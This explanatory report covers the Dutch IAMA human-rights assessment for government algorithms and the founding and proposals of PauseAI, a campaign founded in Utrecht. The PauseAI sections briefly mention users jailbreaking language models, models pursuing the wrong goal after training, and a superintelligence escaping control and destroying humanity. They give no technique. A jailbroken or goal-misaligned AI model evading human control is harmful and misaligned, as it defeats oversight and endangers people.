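The ministry asked Utrecht University and the Rijks ICT Gilde, a government IT group, to guide organisations through version 1. They carried out 15 pilots in 2023 and 2024, with participants such as The Hague, Haarlem, the tax authority and the military police. The municipality of Utrecht did not take part. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports that too few municipalities applied, so the organisers admitted other bodies but still struggled to fill the places.

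Sceptical participants were "always positively surprised", and many valued hearing from colleagues in other disciplines. They also found the process slow and could not tell when an answer was good enough. Groups ranged from three to twenty people, and one participant had been told to attend without understanding why. The two organisations that ran the pilots disagreed about the standard five hours. The IT group often found this too short to examine data quality or a model's performance, while the university thought participants should do that themselves.

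In some pilots, the team found no infringement of fundamental rights but did find ethical problems serious enough to raise with the people in charge. A team that read the IAMA narrowly could have missed them. Straatman and colleagues also warn that, although a bad result is a reason to change or stop a project, a good result does not show that it should go ahead.

The enthusiasm is weak evidence because the participants had volunteered and the people reporting their reactions had guided the sessions. The university's Data School also sells IAMA courses, according to the announcement of the report by Utrecht University's Centre for Digital Humanities (2024). A later journal article, *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector*, draws on the same 15 pilots, so it is not independent confirmation. The criticisms are more convincing. Julia Straatman, who co-wrote the report, says in the Government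 of the Netherlands' interview *FRAIA in Action* that the assessment often remains a one-off exercise. She praises Rotterdam, which first checks whether an algorithm needs an IAMA and then requires someone to sign off on the results.

### What ten completed assessments contained

At the ministry's request, Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, studied what organisations had written in ten version 1 assessments. They rated all 570 answers, 57 per assessment. They rated an answer "complete" if it covered every element of the question with clear reasons, "sufficient" if it was brief, and "incomplete" if it was missing, irrelevant or partial. "Other" mostly meant that the text was illegible.

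| Part of the IAMA | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why? | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| 2. What? | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| 3. How? | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| 4. Human rights | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

Together, these percentages imply that about 170 of the 570 answers were incomplete. Four assessments were of high quality, while the other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just keywords.

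Three of the ten never made clear what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve, which made it hard to judge in part 4 whether the algorithm was necessary. Teams left the necessity test unfinished more often than any other, usually because they had not looked into alternatives. They often described effects from the organisation's viewpoint instead of the citizen's. When asked how open they could be, several answered "very open", and some had no plan for informing people beyond an entry in the algorithm register.

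A lack of expertise probably explains much of this. Most of the organisations had no human-rights lawyer, and only one could afford advice from an outside specialist. Yet the six privacy assessments they supplied were all reasonable to excellent. Privacy regulators publish detailed guidance, but there is little guidance on how to weigh other rights. Hiring a facilitator for the sessions did not reliably help, because facilitators mostly managed the discussion.

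The ministry invited dozens of organisations, but only five took part. These may have had more confidence in their work than the rest, so the results probably look better than is typical. The researchers judged only whether the answers matched the questions and were consistent, not whether they were true. An organisation can have a good discussion and still fill in the form poorly, and all five said that the IAMA had started an ethical conversation. The interviewers' list of questions included whether an IAMA had ever led an organisation to conclude that it could not use an algorithm. The report does not include the answers, so it does not show whether the assessment stops bad projects.

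### What version 2 fixes

The evaluation does not cover version 2, which appeared after the researchers had finished their draft. Several of its changes nevertheless address the faults they found:

- The question on responsibilities, which six of the ten assessments had answered incompletely, now has separate boxes for development, use and maintenance.
- The guidance explains bias with examples. Many teams had confused it with poor data quality.
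- Part 3 has direct questions about who may suffer harm and whether they have a say.
- The form clearly requires someone with authority to make the final decision.

According to Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), the update also simplified the tool. Most of the explanation, which filled about three quarters of version 1's 95 pages, is now in a separate document. But the form now has 68 numbered questions, up from 57. Teams can skip some, depending on the type of algorithm and whether the law settles part 4, though even the shortest route has about 55. The form also has no quick preliminary check, which pilot participants wanted and Blijden and colleagues recommend, and it does not solve the lack of human-rights lawyers.

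### Difficulties with general-purpose AI

An IAMA requires a clear purpose, but a general-purpose chatbot can both summarise letters and help to assess benefit claims. Public bodies also usually buy such models from outside suppliers and cannot find out exactly what data went into them or what biases they contain.

Gerards and colleagues advise teams to define specific uses, assess those, and take steps to prevent others. Teams should request documentation from the supplier and examine the model's output for bias, since they often cannot inspect the training data. This approach could work for a chatbot that only answers questions about waste collection. It is much less convincing for an assistant on every official's computer, because the organisation would have to predict how hundreds of people will use it. The responsible official or politician must accept or reject the risk from any remaining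 bias.

### Whether public bodies have to do it

Parliament has tried to make the IAMA compulsory. In 2022 the House of Representatives adopted a motion asking the government to require it before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. A 2023 motion called for central government to register all its high-risk algorithms and carry out an IAMA for each. That year the minister responsible for digitalisation also promised the Senate that public bodies would carry out, repeat and publish human-rights assessments of AI. Motions do not change the law, however. Straatman and colleagues report that the cabinet agreed to require a human-rights assessment for new high-risk AI and algorithms that the government develops, but said only that organisations "can" publish the results.

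Article 27 of the AI Act goes further in one respect, because it is binding law. Before using a high-risk AI system, public bodies and private providers of public services must describe:

- the process in which they will use it
- how long and how often they will use it
- the groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific harm those people may suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what they will do if the risks materialise, including how they will handle complaints

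Version 2 of the IAMA marks the questions, mostly in part 3, that correspond to these requirements. The requirements do not include showing that the system is necessary or comparing it with alternatives, so a public body could probably satisfy Article 27 without completing the hardest steps of part 4. The duty also does not cover impactful algorithms outside the high-risk category.

Blijden and colleagues write that the duty applies from August 2026, which matches the Act's original timetable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone the rules for systems such as those used in public benefits to December 2027 at the latest. Public bodies should therefore check the Act's current text before relying on the August date.

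The FRIA could add to the paperwork, since organisations already enter much of the same information in the IAMA, the DPIA and the algorithm register. Some interviewees want to merge the IAMA with the DPIA, while others want to keep them separate. Blijden and colleagues suggest a merger only as a topic for further research. A guide to using the two together already exists, but several of the organisations had barely heard of it.

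## PauseAI's founding and Utrecht's AI safety groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and it now has chapters in more than a dozen countries. It campaigns to stop companies from training AI systems too powerful for anyone to control, whereas the municipality's reviews deal with algorithms that government already uses.

### From seven protesters to an international organisation

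Meindertsma ran the software company Ontola and had co-founded Argu, an online platform for involving people in decision-making. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risks from AI (risks to humanity's survival). In Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), he told host Spencer Greenberg that he had read about AI safety for about seven years as an interesting but distant problem. OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4 convinced him that the danger could arrive within his lifetime, and perhaps soon.

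Seven people came to the first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to speak. Meindertsma approached a journalist there, and Politico published an article about the group.

In February 2024 the campaign gained a legal entity, the Dutch foundation Stichting PauseAI. PauseAI's *Legal Information* gives an address in Zeist, near Utrecht, and lists Meindertsma as chairman of an unpaid board of three. In *Legal entitiy / entities for PauseAI*, a thread on the group's Discord server, an organiser suggested a Dutch foundation because he lived in the Netherlands and other campaign groups, such as Greenpeace, had their legal headquarters there.

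Maxime Fournes is now PauseAI's chief executive. The organisation's website lists chapter leads for 12 countries, including France, Germany, Nigeria and Kenya, and a separate head for the UK. The Netherlands is not on the list, although the foundation is Dutch. PauseAI has more than 2,000 members on its Discord server and over 100 volunteers. The number of volunteers is probably the better guide to its strength, since joining a chat server takes little commitment.

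PauseAI gets its money from donations, grants and merchandise. In mid-2026 its leaders said that it had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and that its funds would run out in October, but it was still holding rallies in November. The British chapter cost about £100,000 a year, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, and had secured funding only until the end of June 2026.

### Which training runs the pause would cover

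The threshold for the proposed training ban has changed several times. In a 2023 opinion article, Otto Barten and Meindertsma called on governments to prohibit the training of any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4. PauseAI (2024) added numbers to the threshold, and PauseAI (2025) removed GPT-4 from it. Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, and is secretary of PauseAI's board.

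| Version | Models covered | Countries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 article | Likely to exceed GPT-4, judged by the computation used in training | The US and UK first, others later |
| October 2024 | Over 10¹² parameters, or over 10²⁵ operations in training, or expected to exceed GPT-4 | All members of the United Nations |
| February 2025 | The same two numbers, or an expected score above 86% on the MMLU test | All countries, with the US and China crucial and no single country able to veto the treaty |

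Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Operations are the individual arithmetic steps that computers carry out to train it. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This model has only a tenth of the parameters specified in the first criterion, but the pause would cover it under the second. Narrow systems, such as software that recognises cancer in medical images, would remain legal.

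MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored about 86% on it in 2023, so the new wording left the threshold roughly where it was. Leading models have since passed that score, so the pause would now stop practically every new flagship model.

A regulator would have to apply the exam criterion before training starts. Meindertsma told Greenberg that it is very hard to predict what a new system will be able to do, which is why he favours a general threshold. A limit on computation is easier to check, but better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations. The 2023 article proposed adjusting the limit for these improvements, whereas the later versions give fixed numbers.

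### Who would enforce the pause, and what would end it

PauseAI wants an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would have to approve new training runs above a set size, and the proposal suggests 1 billion parameters. That is a thousandth of the pause's trillion-parameter threshold, so many developers not covered by the pause would still need a permit. The agency would also have to approve each model's release, after independent testers had checked the model for dangerous capabilities.

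PauseAI (2026) calls this body the AI Safety Agency and would give its member countries more power. A large enough coalition could veto the release of a superhuman system even if it were safe, for instance because they objected to the values its makers had given it.

The condition for ending the pause is much less exact than the threshold for starting it. PauseAI wants developers to show that they can build the systems safely and that these will stay under democratic control. Barten and Meindertsma asked for a decisive solution to the alignment problem (how to make an AI reliably act on human values) and for progress on whose values those should be. In 2024 Meindertsma spoke of "provably safe" AI, with a mathematical guarantee against very dangerous behaviour. Greenberg objected that a model able to find security flaws in software can help both defenders and attackers, so no proof could make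 it safe. Meindertsma agreed that provably safe AI might be impossible to build and admitted that his proposal was "a bit vague". He argued that governments can reverse a pause but that creating a superhuman AI is irreversible.

### How it differs from a ban and from shorter halts

A ban, unlike a pause, has no planned end. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes an American bill that contains both. The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules. Unlike the pause PauseAI proposes, this one could end without a breakthrough in safety research.

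PauseAI accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, and says that governments should then never allow the training it wants paused, which would make the pause effectively a permanent ban. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers it unlikely that a halt would last extremely long, because people would not forget about a technology they expected to be so useful. But her argument is about whether people would want to restart, and under PauseAI's terms they would also need to solve the safety problem.

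In March 2023, an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Few people defended that exact demand. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander recounts that the organisers of a debate on pausing AI could not find anyone to argue for a six-month pause. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare their next big models anyway, so the situation after the pause would be the same as before it. PauseAI avoids this problem by calling for a pause that ends when a condition is met instead of on a set date.

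A company can also stop on its own and choose when to start again, while its competitors remain free to continue. This can give one laboratory time to fix a fault, but PauseAI is trying to stop the race between all laboratories.

### Could advanced AI cause a catastrophe?

Barten and Meindertsma argue in their article that AI able to do most mental work as well as people could also do AI research. It could then help build a better system, which could build a better one still. If the resulting system were far more intelligent than people and had a goal that conflicted with theirs, it might destroy humanity as a side effect, much as people have wiped out other species while producing food. Barten and Meindertsma compare humanity's chances with those of an amateur playing chess against Magnus Carlsen.

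A commenter criticized this comparison on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The commenter argued that the smarter side can lose if it starts from a worse position. For example, they said they could beat a top chess program that played without its queen, and that an angry bear would defeat a person with a PhD. They added that people can expect Carlsen to win because of his past games, but have no past wars between humans and AI to judge from. Another reader replied that an AI would have enormous advantages in speed and knowledge.

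The commenter is right about the analogy. But the case for a pause requires only a serious risk of disaster, and Meindertsma makes a more modest argument for that risk in the interview. A few abilities may be dangerous in combination, even if an AI doesn't surpass people at everything. If an AI could cheaply find unknown flaws in widely used software, attackers could exploit them at once, while defenders would need weeks to repair their systems.

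Other critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. Nadia Benaissa argues this in *Nu het AI-monster zich tegen de maker keert* (2026), written for Bits of Freedom, the Dutch organisation that examined Utrecht's algorithm files. Walraven (2026), in *Doomerism does not dominate the AI debate by coincidence*, writes that a focus on hypothetical risks obscures the actual damage. Meindertsma acknowledges present harms but concentrates on future ones because they could be much worse. The critics could be right about priorities even if the danger of extinction is real.

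### Are safety methods ready?

In 2024, Meindertsma cited as evidence that users had "jailbroken" almost every large language model, using prompts that made it break its own safety rules. Greenberg pointed out that a flashlight is not provably safe either, because someone can use it as a club. Meindertsma could not say exactly how safe an AI should have to be, and wanted a group of experts to set the standard. Barten and Meindertsma also cite models that pursue the wrong goal after training, a problem OpenAI had called an open research question.

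Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, draws the opposite conclusion from this in *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. She argues that if safety methods are immature, researchers need to test them on increasingly capable models, and a pause would deprive them of that feedback. Greenberg suggested that Altman probably holds a similar view, that developers should build a version, find and fix its faults, then build the next.

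Barten and Meindertsma reply that trial and error works only if people survive the errors, and they might not survive the first uncontrolled superintelligence. Belrose's approach makes sense if models become harder to control in small steps, because each step gives useful warning, but not if a model could go from manageable to uncontrollable in a single training run. Nobody can rule out such a sudden change, which is a reason for caution, but PauseAI also needs to explain how researchers would prove a method safe for systems they would not be allowed to build.

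### Can countries agree on a halt and verify it?

PauseAI bases its case for verification on computer chips. The largest models need huge numbers of specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Governments could track the chips from the factory, inspect data centres, monitor electricity use and reward whistleblowers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which Meindertsma co-wrote, proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to computing power.

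Scher (2025), who supports a treaty, uses arms control as a model in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* but concedes that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

Belrose doubts that a worldwide agreement will ever happen, and expects a partial one to favour those who stay outside it. Companies in pausing countries could secretly rent computers abroad. The least cautious researchers would work for foreign laboratories, which they could do remotely. Governments that had not paused would welcome the investment and try to take the lead.

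PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* accepts much of this. It warns that a national pause might let a less cooperative country develop the first human-level AI, which is why PauseAI wants a global treaty. Yet the 2025 proposal also states that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", above all the United States. These positions are hard to combine because, although an American pause might give other governments the confidence to sign, it would carry the risk PauseAI describes until they did.

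A pause could also preserve the lead of whoever is ahead. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for one in September 2026, Dutch experts were sceptical. NPO Radio 1's *Techexperts cynisch over AI-pauze Anthropic* quotes a comparison with nuclear weapons, which America had but did not want other countries to have. PauseAI's agency would partly address this by giving many countries votes, but it would still have to persuade China to accept inspections.

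### Would a pause lead to a sudden jump?

Computers would keep improving during a pause. Belrose calculates that the computing power a given sum buys will grow 16-fold in ten years (2⁴) and 256-fold in twenty (2⁸) if it doubles every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $6 million after a ten-year pause. If governments lifted the pause all at once, companies could use the added computing power immediately, and AI might advance too fast for anyone to respond. Researchers call this a hardware overhang.

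PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* calls the concern serious, although it cites arguments that an overhang is unlikely. It proposes pausing the relevant hardware improvements too. The agency could also reduce the jump by approving larger training runs in stages, since Belrose's scenario assumes that all the limits end at once.

Extending the pause to hardware makes it much harder to agree on. PauseAI expects that people may eventually be able to train dangerous models for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on home computers, so its long-term plan includes limits on chip development and on publishing more efficient algorithms. The 2024 and 2025 versions compared the publishing limits to bans on illegal pornography, and the 2026 version cites restrictions on dangerous biological research. These measures would extend a rule for a handful of companies to chipmakers and academic computer scientists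 all over the world.

### Does public pressure work?

Meindertsma's theory in 2024 was that journalists would cover a protest, people would talk about the subject, and politicians would eventually notice. PauseAI cites polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans support a pause. Greenberg replied that people may say so to a pollster and still vote on health care or schools. Meindertsma largely agreed, and had already noticed that newspapers lost interest after the first few protests. PauseAI's leaders now say their task is to organise worried voters so that politicians can count them. They report that Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support.

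The protests have grown. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that two people attended the first one in Britain, in 2023. In early 2026, PauseAI UK and other groups organised a march past AI companies' London offices, where PauseAI UK counted about 300 people. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported that a rally on 21 November drew around 1,000. These numbers are still small for a movement that hopes to change the policies of great powers. In Germany, Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* discussed in September why so few people were protesting despite worry about AI.

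PauseAI probably cannot take credit for most of the recent growth. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the industry of ignoring the risk of extinction. Miailhe recounts in *Als AI één kans op vijf heeft om ons te vernietigen* that Amodei published an essay on slowing AI development days later. IBTimes UK's *10% Chance of Extinction* (2026) reports that protesters outside Downing Street that month quoted another warning from inside Anthropic, of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, described three years of steady growth and then a sudden change after Coxon spoke out. The earlier work may still have mattered, because it gave people who became worried in September an organisation to join.

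Its effect on policy is harder to establish. More than 60 British politicians signed PauseAI UK's open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which PauseAI accuses of breaking its safety commitments. The signatures show that the group can reach politicians, but not that DeepMind changed anything. PauseAI's leaders also say that their conference at the European Parliament led Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, to suggest restrictions on developing AI beyond certain levels of capability. Even by their account, Benifei only suggested these restrictions.

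Others now make similar demands. WeMove Europe's *AI voor mensen, niet voor techmiljardairs!* (2026) is a petition for a temporary pause, and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* covers an American protest in October for a freeze on rapid AI development. Anthropic argued in June for a "pause button" backed by worldwide agreements, according to Nieuws.nl's *Anthropic wil ‘pauzeknop’ voor geavanceerde AI* (2026). PauseAI made the demand years earlier, but that does not prove it persuaded the others. Governments have not signed the treaty PauseAI wants. Walraven describes the agreement AI executives and President Donald Trump reached in late September as a text of little more than 300 words.

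### Effective altruism and the groups in Utrecht

PauseAI shares many concerns with effective altruists, but the relationship is uneasy. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a fundraising post for PauseAI US, the writer recalls spending a great deal of time on demanding questions in a donation contest without winning prize money. The writer no longer thinks it is worth trying to convince effective altruists. PauseAI US has its own leadership, so the post is not a statement by the Dutch foundation.

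PauseAI's *About Us* page credits Meindertsma alone with the founding. Neither that page nor the foundation's 2026 policy plan mentions an effective-altruism or AI safety group in Utrecht, though such groups may well be active in the city.
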